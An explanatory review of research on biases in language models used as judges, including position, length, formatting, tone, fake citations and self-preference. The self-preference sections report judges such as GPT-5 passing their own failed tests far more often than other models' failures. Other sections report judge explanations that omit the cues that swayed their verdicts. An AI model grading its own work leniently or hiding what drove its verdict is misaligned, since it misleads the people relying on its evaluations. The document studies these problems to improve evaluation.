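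Soumik tested five judges in 2025, including GPT-4o, and reported almost no position bias. This seems to contradict the 21 points in the table above. The results probably differ because Soumik showed the judges two identical answers and let them declare a tie, while Lukassen and colleagues used different answers and allowed no ties.

Soumik's own data on real MT-Bench answers support the reading that identical answers are too easy a test for position bias. GPT-4o declared a tie on 4% of pairs when it judged each pair in a single order. When Soumik ran both orders and counted every disagreement as a tie, the share rose to 21%.

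The remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. With a decision model, the evaluator can average the two probabilities, which removes the bias because each answer appears once in each position. In Lukassen and colleagues' test, this changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, and only one model's gain was clearly more than chance.

When a judge returns only a verdict, the evaluator has to decide how to count pairs whose verdict changes when the answers are swapped. Soumik counted them as ties, which raised agreement with people on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 points. People had called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so the extra ties were often correct. The same rule lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, where a tie is always wrong because one answer in each pair is clearly better and the other only looks appealing. Swapping the order is still sensible on such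 data, but a disagreement should go to another judge or a person instead of being counted as a tie.

### Length

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored longer answers, as model judges are commonly believed to do, but the judges of 2026 penalize padding. When Lukassen and colleagues added redundant sentences to the worse answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and when they added them to the better one, it rose to 95%. For the 2026 judges, padding the better answer lowered median accuracy from 97% to 85%, while padding the worse one made almost no difference.

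Soumik found that the direction of length bias depends on the judge. The test used 50 pairs, each with a short answer and a version almost three times as long that added no facts. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so an unbiased judge would get 0. Three judges leaned towards the longer answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and, most of all, Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44). Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly the other way, at −0.12, and GPT-4o was almost neutral, at −0.04. Claude's score amounts to only six verdicts out of 50, so it is weak evidence that Claude prefers short answers.

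The same judges favoured longer answers when the extra length was useful. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and the judges chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases.

JudgeBiasBench reports worse results, with o4-mini losing 30.5% of its correct verdicts when the answers' lengths were changed. The test lengthens the worse answer and shortens the better one, and the shortening may remove useful content despite a check by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

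No prompt has fixed this bias reliably. None of the nine strategies Soumik compared, including a plain prompt, reduced it in every judge. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score from −0.04 to +0.26. An evaluator who needs short answers should set a word limit rather than rely on the judge to score brevity correctly.

### Formatting

The largest bias in Soumik's study was a preference for markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. The judges compared markdown and plain-prose versions of the same answers, in both orders. On the same scale from −1 to +1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3 70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10.

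Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it is not automatically a bias. Soumik and one other person therefore compared versions of 30 answers with and without markdown. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance. The judges probably overvalue markdown, but the check is too small to show by how much.

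The preference also depends on the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics, where lists and headings can help a reader follow the steps. For creative writing, their preference scores were +0.25 and 0.00, and GPT-4o preferred prose, at −0.45.

Soumik recommends giving all answers the same format before judging. The study did not measure how this affects accuracy, and reformatting would be a mistake where layout is part of the task. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only partly, lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to +0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's to +0.49. Lukassen and colleagues did not test formatting, so their results do not show whether 2026 judges still have this preference.

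### Tone and citations: bias or sound judgment?

Emotional tone had the largest effect in Lukassen and colleagues' study. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote correct answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. One angry version begins: "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" When the better answer had such a tone, the 2026 judges' median accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. Sad, angry and fearful versions changed at least 75% of the median judge's verdicts, and cheerful ones changed 44%. Adding the same tones to the worse answer had little effect, because the judges already preferred the better one.

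In JudgeBiasBench, by contrast, emotional tone appears to have little effect, reversing only 5.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts and 6.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. These low figures do not contradict the large effect, because the benchmark adds the emotional tone to the worse answer, and a judge that dislikes emotion would still choose the better one.

Part of this reaction is arguably reasonable. An angry reply to a customer is bad even when its facts are right. Both answers in this test were also correct and differed mainly in clarity and coherence, so a rewrite that made the better answer less clear removed its main advantage. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only rewrites with equal clarity could isolate the effect of tone. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, which also suggests that some damaged the answer.

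The objection is even stronger for citations. The median accuracy of the 2026 judges was 67% without a citation, 89% when the worse answer had one and 31% when the better answer had one. But GPT-4-Turbo had invented all the citations. In one example, an answer about a young bird leaving its nest includes a made-up quotation on the subject from Nelson Mandela. A judge has good reason to distrust an answer with an invented source, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was arguably the worse judge for still rewarding citations. Lukassen and colleagues note that determining whether the newer judges are wrong would require a test with real citations.

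The evaluator can avoid some of this ambiguity by deciding in advance whether tone and sources matter. If they do, the rubric should list them as separate criteria, and someone has to check whether the sources exist. If they don't, the evaluator should test the judge by adding the feature to each answer in turn, because neither study offers a prompt that stops the judge from reacting to it.

### Popularity, names and dates

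A sentence such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better" changed at most 6 verdicts per 100 beyond chance among the judges of 2026. Some decision models are much easier to sway. Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts per 100 beyond chance as an ordinary judge, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27.

Such claims can also affect the score when a judge grades a single answer, a task closer to rubric grading than choosing between two answers. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), seven judges scored answers from 1 to 10 with and without seven kinds of irrelevant cue. Negative cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and by 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Positive cues had much less effect.

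The strongest negative cue for Llama-3.1-8B was a note that most reviewers found the answer unhelpful, which lowered scores by 1.56 points. A note that most reviewers liked the answer also lowered scores slightly.

Labels that give an answer's date or author can also change verdicts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one answer "old (1950)" and the other "new (2025)", then swapped the labels. On 100 pairs of creative texts, the swap changed the rate at which judges chose the first answer by amounts ranging from 9 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. All six judges were older models. Preferring the newer answer can be sensible on factual questions, but there is little reason to do so when judging short stories.

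When vote counts, ratings, dates and model names appear outside the answer, the evaluator can simply delete them before calling the judge, so they cannot affect the verdict. But deleting a claim of popularity from the answer itself changes the text being evaluated.

### What the judge's explanation leaves out

Reading a judge's explanations is a poor way to find these biases. Marioriyad and colleagues checked whether the explanations mentioned a label when it influenced the verdicts. The judges mentioned labels naming the source of an answer, such as a human or a language model, in at most 2% of cases. Most judges never mentioned the date labels.

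The exceptions were Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B on factual questions, which mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their explanations, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On creative texts, they mentioned the date in 0% and 5% of cases.

The prompt asked for only a concise reason, so the judges may have left out many other influences too. Mentioning a cue also doesn't prove that it had any effect. In an example from Lukassen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentions the alleged 90% majority, says that popularity doesn't measure accuracy, and chooses the better answer. Whether or not an explanation mentions a feature, changing the feature and comparing verdicts is more reliable than reading the explanation.

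### Where the biases come from

The usual explanation is that judges learn these biases in training. Developers ask people to choose between two answers, train a reward model to predict their choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose longer and more polished answers, the language model can learn to treat length and polish as signs of quality and apply the same standard when it judges.

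The evidence for this is plausible but indirect. Earlier studies cited by Lukassen and colleagues found that rich formatting and fake references sway people too, and that reward models favour long answers. Zhou and colleagues found that a reward model trained on a larger and cleaner set of preferences lost 11% of its correct verdicts on their benchmark, while an earlier model of the same size and series lost 21%. They also suspect that some stylistic preferences begin in pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text.

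Human preferences for length cannot fully explain how judges treat length, because the judges of 2026 mark padded answers down. Developers may have changed the training to discourage padding, but they do not publish the training data, and Lukassen and colleagues say they cannot attribute the differences between judges to training.

Xu and colleagues looked for the biases inside three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. At each layer, a language model represents what it has read as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The team took cases where adding an irrelevant cue to an answer had substantially changed its score, and compared the hidden states with and without the cue. Cues of the same kind shifted the hidden states in similar directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, three to five directions captured most of the effect of each kind of cue.

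They then changed the hidden states directly:

h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the original hidden state, v is the direction for a bias and α sets the strength and sign of the change. Adding the direction while the judge read a clean answer produced the low scores typical of a negative cue. Subtracting it while the judge read an answer with the cue moved the score back towards the original. A random direction of the same strength moved scores less than a tenth as much. The direction for a different bias had an effect between the two, so the biases seem to share part of their mechanism.

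The experiment is good evidence that these directions can control the scores. Xu and colleagues caution that it does not prove that cues normally affect a judge through these directions, or show how training created them.

The directions also help predict which scores are unfair. On three benchmarks that the team had not used to find the directions, a simple predictor based on them reached an AUC of 0.82, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen unfair score as more suspicious than a randomly chosen fair one 82% of the time. A language model that read only the text reached 0.63. The method requires access to the judge's hidden states, which companies that sell models through an interface generally do not provide.

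### Treating several biases at once

Some remedies are meant to make the judge more careful in general. Soumik's best strategy on MT-Bench combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning and gave the judge each pair of answers in both orders. The table shows how well this strategy, a plain prompt and step-by-step reasoning alone each agreed with the human or reference labels.

| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | MT-Bench: reasoning | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: plain | LLMBar: reasoning | LLMBar: combined |
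|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

The combined strategy clearly helped Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on MT-Bench, but it made three judges worse on LLMBar, probably largely because it records a tie whenever a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. Step-by-step reasoning alone never lowered agreement in these tests, so it is the safer default. Most of its gains were small, however, and it can increase a judge's preference for longer answers, as it did in GPT-4o.

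Another approach adds a separate model that reviews the judge's verdicts for signs of bias. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) reports that such a detector raised accuracy by 18.5% and consistency by 10.9% on average. Zhou and colleagues instead trained judges on pairs in which the worse answer has the attractive but irrelevant feature, and report less bias with little loss of general accuracy. In their work on JudgeBiasBench, they also found that several existing specially trained judges were less robust than general-purpose models, so training a model to judge is not enough by itself to make it robust.

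A judge's confidence can help an evaluator decide which verdicts to review. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, irrelevant features changed 30% of the verdicts that decision models had given with a probability below 0.6, but 3% of those above 0.9. Confidence was a much poorer guide when the better answer had an emotional tone, which reversed about half of the verdicts above 0.9, or an invented citation, which reversed 14%.

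Since the biases differ so much between judges, an evaluator should test the judge that will do the grading, on the kind of answers it will grade. The full set of 15,195 requests cost $5 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $111 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. An evaluator who uses rubric grading would need to adapt the tests, because Lukassen and colleagues asked judges only to choose between two answers.

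## Why does a judge share the blind spots of models like itself?

A judge may overrate bullet points no matter which model wrote them, but judges can also overrate particular models, most often themselves. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers more than those of unrelated models. Family preference is the same tendency towards other models from the same series or developer. Both are a problem for a company that builds its refund assistant on one model and then uses that model, or another from the same family, to grade the replies.

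Researchers have proposed three main causes. A judge may prefer text that resembles its own output. It may miss an error because it would make the same error itself. It may also share another model's preferences because one of them was trained on the other's answers. The remedy depends on the cause, since a correct reference answer can help a judge that would get the question wrong but does little to change its preference for a certain style.

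### Familiar writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models that were better at recognising their own outputs also favoured them more, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) recount in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) suggested familiarity as the cause instead. Text has low "perplexity" for a language model when the model considers its words likely. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for it, so a judge that prefers familiar text would favour its own answers even without recognising them.

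### Errors the judge would make too

Suppose the refund policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery, and the model behind the assistant takes this to mean 30 days from the order. If the same model is the judge, it will probably misread the policy the same way and pass the assistant's wrong reply. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, found evidence of this on tasks with known answers. Judges were especially prone to favour their own wrong answers on questions they handled poorly themselves.

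Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, describe an image caption in which Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook wood in a photograph for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not there. As a judge, Gemini gave this caption a perfect score of 1.0, while its average score for its own captions was 0.76. Most of the other 11 models scored the caption below their own averages. One caption cannot establish the cause, but a judge that also misidentifies the wood as beehives would have no basis for marking them as an error.

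Errors like this can inflate the score a judge gives itself, even if it grades every model's answers the same way. Suppose the judge and an unrelated model each answer 100 questions and get 20 wrong. The judge passes half of all wrong answers on the 20 questions it got wrong itself and 5% of wrong answers on the other 80, whichever model wrote them.

All 20 of the judge's own errors fall on its 20 difficult questions, so it passes 10 of those errors. Only 5 of the other model's 20 errors fall there, so the judge passes 5 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.05 = 3.25 of that model's errors. If it makes no other mistakes, the judge gives itself 90 points and the other model about 83, although both deserve 80.

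### Tastes passed on through training data

Developers often train a "student" model on answers written by a "teacher" model, a practice called distillation. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a teacher gives its own student better grades. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The team trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three teachers then compared the students' answers in pairs.

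The researchers measured each student's win rate twice, once with its own teacher as judge and once with the other student's teacher. The inflation is the percentage by which the first win rate exceeds the average of the two. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, the average is 50%, and the inflation is (60 − 50) ÷ 50 = 20%. The preference leakage score is the mean inflation for the two students.

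| Teachers | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28.7% | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13.1% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −1.5% | 1.0% |

These scores are for Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions. All the large scores involve Gemini. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't show that these two judge without bias, because two teachers with similar preferences would also score near zero. Choosing a judge from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee different preferences.

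The effect grew with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data and was largest for the smallest student models. Li and colleagues suspect that small models mainly pick up surface features such as format. Evaluators usually cannot check for this problem because most developers do not disclose their training data.

Image captioning also shows signs of inheritance. Koyama and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 favoured the captions of two successors, whose developers had reused parts of the LLaVA training pipeline. Models built on Qwen favoured each other in 9 of 12 pairings. The team presumes that shared components and training data caused these preferences but could not test this.

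### Measuring self-preference with code

It is usually hard to tell whether a judge overrates its own answers, because nobody has the correct verdicts. Pombal and colleagues got correct verdicts by using two benchmarks that code can grade. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench has programming problems with tests for the submitted programs. The study used 177 of these problems, with 5,685 tests.

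The team turned every instruction and every test into a rubric criterion. Twelve models did the tasks, and the same 12 then judged whether each answer met each criterion. The judges had to decide by reading the answer, while code supplied the truth. The measure of self-preference is

ratio = share of its own failed criteria that the judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failed criteria that it passes

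A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Models from the judge's own family do not count as unrelated.

GPT-5's programs failed 337 tests on LiveCodeBench. As a judge, GPT-5 marked 128 of those failures (38.0%) as passes, compared with an average of 1.9% of the failures by unrelated models. The ratio of these two rates, 20.15, was the highest in the study. Eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1 on this benchmark.

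| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Accuracy | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 |
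| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 can have both the highest accuracy and the highest ratio because accuracy covers all verdicts and the ratio covers only failed tests. GPT-5 rarely fails a test, so its 128 false passes are about 2% of its verdicts on its own programs and 0.2% of its verdicts overall.

The ratio also depends heavily on how well the judge grades other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 each passed 38.0% of their own failures, but Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio is only 1.71 because it also passed 22.3% of unrelated models' failures. GPT-5's ratio is almost 12 times as high because it is much stricter with other models. Llama 4 Scout passed 67.8% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio would be below 1.5 even if it passed all of its own.

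A ratio of 20 also makes the effect on the score sound larger than it is. GPT-5's programs actually passed about 94% of the tests, and the false passes would raise that to about 96%. An unrelated model with equally many failures would gain about 0.1 points. A two-point gain can still decide which of two leading models comes first. Anyone who reports the ratio should also give the two shares behind it.

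The evidence from IFEval is weaker. Eleven of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53. The interval is wide because GPT-5 failed only 32 instructions and, as a judge, wrongly passed 7 of those failures. With 5 false passes instead of 7, its ratio would have been 1.05.

IFEval shows how badly judges can do on criteria that code checks easily. When unrelated models failed to follow an instruction, Gemma 3 27B passed them 88% of the time. It was still right in 89% of its verdicts overall, because models follow most of these instructions. Even GPT-5 passed 15% of unrelated models' failures.

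On the same benchmark, judges showed considerably stronger self-preference when they compared two answers than when they used a rubric or gave a single score. A judge may recognise its own answer more easily when that answer appears beside another model's.

### Are a strong model's mistakes just harder to see?

A strong model fails mostly on hard problems, where its programs may contain subtle bugs that any judge would miss. Weak models also make obvious mistakes, which lower the average in the ratio's denominator. GPT-5 could therefore have a high ratio without favouring itself.

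Pombal and colleagues found that this explains part of the result. They measured how hard an answer was to grade by how often the 12 judges were right about it. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests belonged to programs on which the judges were right less than 70% of the time, compared with 19% for the small Gemma 3 4B. When they compared only programs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three groups, and to zero in the easiest group.

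They also compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, on only the tests that both had failed. The ratio was 5.45 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.33 against Qwen 3 235B. Both intervals are wide, but their lower ends are 3.07 and 6.45, so difficulty probably doesn't explain everything. The comparison is still imperfect because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, one through a subtle slip and the other because it barely works.

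When a panel of five judges from different families, including GPT-5, graded by majority vote, the ratio for GPT-5's programs dropped from 20.15 to 4.18, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, the panel made no clear difference for any single member.

GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so whenever the panel passed a failed test, at least two other judges had also voted to pass it. The remaining ratio of 4.18 therefore cannot come from GPT-5's self-preference alone. Models from other companies also missed many of GPT-5's mistakes.

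The evidence that judges favour models from their own family is uncertain in the same way. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a ratio of 8.95 for GPT-5's programs and 5.97 for its own. This could mean that it favours a related model, or that GPT-5's mistakes are harder to see.

The study also used nine open judges to test the explanations from 2024. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its other answers. That fits the recognition theory, although a judge may be more likely to claim an answer that looks correct to it. The differences were smaller on the other benchmarks. Familiarity could not explain the whole effect, since the ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of programs with the lowest perplexity.

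### Comparing wrong answers to the same question

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate favouritism from uncertainty more strictly. They take questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than another model's, and ask the judge to choose between the two. Then they replace the judge's answer with a similarly bad one from a third model and ask again:

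self-preference = probability of choosing its own worse answer − probability of choosing the third model's worse answer

In the example with 100 questions, the judge passes half of the wrong answers to its 20 difficult questions. This kind of comparison would give 50% − 50% = 0, which is correct for a judge that ignores authorship. The ratio used by Pombal and colleagues would be 50% ÷ 16%, or about 3.

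Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. After they corrected for this uncertainty, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers.

In a reading test, for instance, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answer less often (33.5% of the time) than other models' wrong answers (about 41%), so the 33.5% figure alone doesn't show self-preference.

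Models varied considerably around this average. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models had no self-preference left after the correction. The remaining self-preference was 4.9 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.2 for the 14-billion model and 11.9 for the 32-billion model. Other models decided which answers were better, so their errors may affect these figures. Still, it would be unwise to assume that 90% of a much stronger judge's self-preference is harmless uncertainty, particularly given GPT-5's results on code.

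Uncertainty alone can distort a ranking of models. The judge in the example does not favour any model, yet it scores itself almost seven points above an equally good one. The study's correction identifies why the score is inflated but does not lower it.

### When code cannot supply the truth

Most open-ended answers have criteria that code cannot check. To study these criteria, Pombal and colleagues used HealthBench's medical conversations and treated the majority vote of five models as the truth. GPT-5 again had the highest ratio, at only 1.54. Five of the 12 judges had ratios below 1, including both Claude models and both Llama models.

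The team then measured the effect on the final score, after correcting for how generous each judge was in general. Gemma 3 4B overscored itself by almost 11 points on a 100-point scale, GPT-5 by 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.5. The largest figure comes from a small model that makes a poor judge, so GPT-5's is more relevant to someone choosing a judge today. By the panel's verdicts, GPT-5 scored 71 and the runner-up, gpt-oss-120b, scored 63, so GPT-5's bias would not have changed first place here, but many leading models are closer together than that.

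The panel is an imperfect reference because several of the tested judges belonged to it, which probably hides some of their bias. When the team removed gpt-oss-120b, a relative of GPT-5, from the panel, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

Self-preference was also stronger in conversations about communication, emergency referrals and global health, although the estimate for communication is very uncertain. It was slightly stronger on criteria with negative points, which raised the odds of an overly generous verdict on the judge's own answer by another 8%.

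In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers of roughly equal quality, so that a judge could not prefer its own answer just because it was better. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 questions. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale.

Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equal one, in both orders. The team calculated how often each model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when other models had written both answers.

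LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with 43% in the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models, choosing its own answer in 19% of pairs, compared with 42% in the baseline. In total, eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed no clear preference.

Seven of the 20 were poor judges even when one answer was much better, so their results mean little. Of the other 13, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others and three were close to neutral.

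These figures depend on the two models that decided which answers were equal, and the rank correlation between their scores was only 0.66. If both overrated Claude's answers, Claude was right to reject its own answers. The baseline also doesn't remove the effect of a judge's style preferences, as the study intended it to. Suppose a judge prefers long answers and also writes them. In the baseline, the longer answer is equally likely to be the one counted, so the preference cancels out. In comparisons with the judge's own answers, the judge's answer tends to be the longer one, so its preference for length looks like self-preference.

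In a November 2026 study, *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro had six models answer 150 prompts and rate all the answers from 1 to 10. Five of the six rated their own answers higher than the other judges did on average. This self-preference was clear for four of them and came to 0.38 points overall. It was largest for Gemma 4 26B, at 0.82 points, and close to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5. The design does not separate favouritism from errors that the judge shares with its own answers.

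Three of these six judges were diffusion models, which refine a whole block of text at once instead of writing one word after another. As a group, the six showed no preference for models that generate text the way they do. Generating text in a similar way does not seem to be enough to produce the kind of preference found within some model families.

### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

Chae and colleagues tested whether a judge favours its own choices when writing style cannot reveal which model made them. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. All ten then rated the selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them. The models had characteristic tastes, since a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

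Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than the others'. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After the team corrected for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It disappeared when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

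This is good evidence that models can have the same taste in content when judging as when answering, without overrating their own work. It is weaker evidence about ordinary answers, because the selections contained no prose whose style could seem familiar to the judge and no facts that it could get wrong.

The team then told the judges that each selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. A selection scored 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as the judge's own than when it was labelled as another model's, while its real author made almost no difference. All ten judges favoured selections labelled as their own. Most raised the scores of these selections and lowered the scores of those attributed to another model, but GPT-5.5 only lowered scores.

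Labels also affected scores for full research proposals. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

An evaluator can delete such labels before calling the judge, as with dates and model names. This takes more care when a model revises its own drafts, because the conversation may already show that the model wrote the draft. Removing the label cannot prevent a judge from recognising its own style or help it catch errors that it would make itself.

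### Reference answers and unrelated judges

The most direct way to supply knowledge a judge lacks is to include a reference solution in the prompt, which helped GPT-4 greatly in the mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues. For an open-ended answer, the reference can be the relevant facts instead of a complete sample answer. The refund judge, for example, could receive the policy and a worked example of how to count the 30 days.

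The reference has to be correct, and the judge should not write it without a check. If the judge misreads the policy, a reference it writes will probably contain the same error and make the wrong verdict look well supported.

References are less reliable against self-preference in general. Koyama and colleagues had their 12 judges score captions with and without human-written references. All 12 favoured their own captions in both cases. References substantially reduced the bias in four models, including GPT-4o, and increased it in four others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. But an image can have many good captions, and the references were only examples, so the experiment does not test what happens when a judge receives the one correct answer to a factual question.

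Asking the judge to reason for longer has produced conflicting results. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of this after correcting for uncertainty. In the IFEval tests by Pombal and colleagues, more reasoning made GPT-5 slightly more accurate but did not clearly lower its ratio (1.71 at low effort, 1.60 at high effort).

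Yang and colleagues had more success with a structured comparison. The judge picks the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer picked on most of the five criteria wins. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. The reduction was 70% in LongCat-Flash-Chat, but most of the bias remained in the other three. The method also makes each judgment more expensive.

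Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, suggest reserving one model family for judging and keeping it out of every system under test. This prevents a judge from grading its own answers or those of a closely related model, and is easy if a suitable judge is available. They warn that some bias may survive because different families learn from overlapping data. An evaluator should therefore ask the developers which models generated their training data. The evaluator also still needs human labels on each model's answers to check whether the judge grades them all by the same standard.

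## Do more judges or stronger judges remove the shared errors?

An evaluator who doesn't trust a single judge can take the majority verdict of several, known as a panel or jury, or pass the difficult cases to a stronger judge. Both remedies work only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of refund replies. The majority verdict is wrong when at least two judges are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of cases, so the panel roughly halves the error rate. If the judges always err on the same replies, the majority is still wrong in 20% of cases, so paying for two extra judges doesn't reduce the error rate.

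Real judges fall somewhere in between. Suppose 20 of every 100 replies are difficult, and each judge misgrades 70% of those and 7.5% of the other 80. Each judge is still wrong on 14 + 6 = 20 replies. The table shows how often the majority vote is wrong if the judges err independently within each group.

| Pattern of errors | One judge | Three judges | Nine judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
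| Concentrated on difficult replies | 20% | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| Always on the same replies | 20% | 20% | 20% |

When errors are concentrated on the difficult replies, nine judges do slightly worse than three. If each judge is wrong on 70% of those replies, a bigger panel is more likely to have a wrong majority on them, and this outweighs the improvement on the easy ones.

### Judges of a different design

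Unlike decision models, ordinary model judges can reason before they answer, so Rao and Callison-Burch had reason to expect the two kinds to err on different cases. In September 2026, they compared the decision model Jev with three ordinary judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks with human labels. In October, they added a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, and a higher-priced model from each of the three ordinary judges' makers.

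In seven of the nine sets of answers, most criteria have ordered levels. On all seven, the judges agreed with each other more than they agreed with people. The table gives the average weighted kappa for Jev and the three inexpensive judges. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes a disagreement more the further apart the two graders' levels are.

| What the judges graded | Agreement between judges | Agreement with human labels |
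|---|---|---|
| Essays by language learners | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Single turns of a conversation | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Whole conversations | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Replies by AI assistants | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Long answers to everyday questions | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Replies in chats about a topic | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Replies in chats with a persona | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Part of this gap arises because Jev and the three inexpensive judges all grade more strictly than the human raters. In the human labels, 36.3% of the essay ratings were in the top two of five levels, but none of these judges put more than 4.2% there. Jev matched the human label exactly 13.4% of the time and Luna 14.1%, while the two human raters matched each other 51.4% of the time.

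Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 most confident errors of Jev, a decision model, from each of the seven sets to see whether other judges would catch them. The three inexpensive judges gave 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The other 10 verdicts could have formed a majority against Jev in at most five cases.

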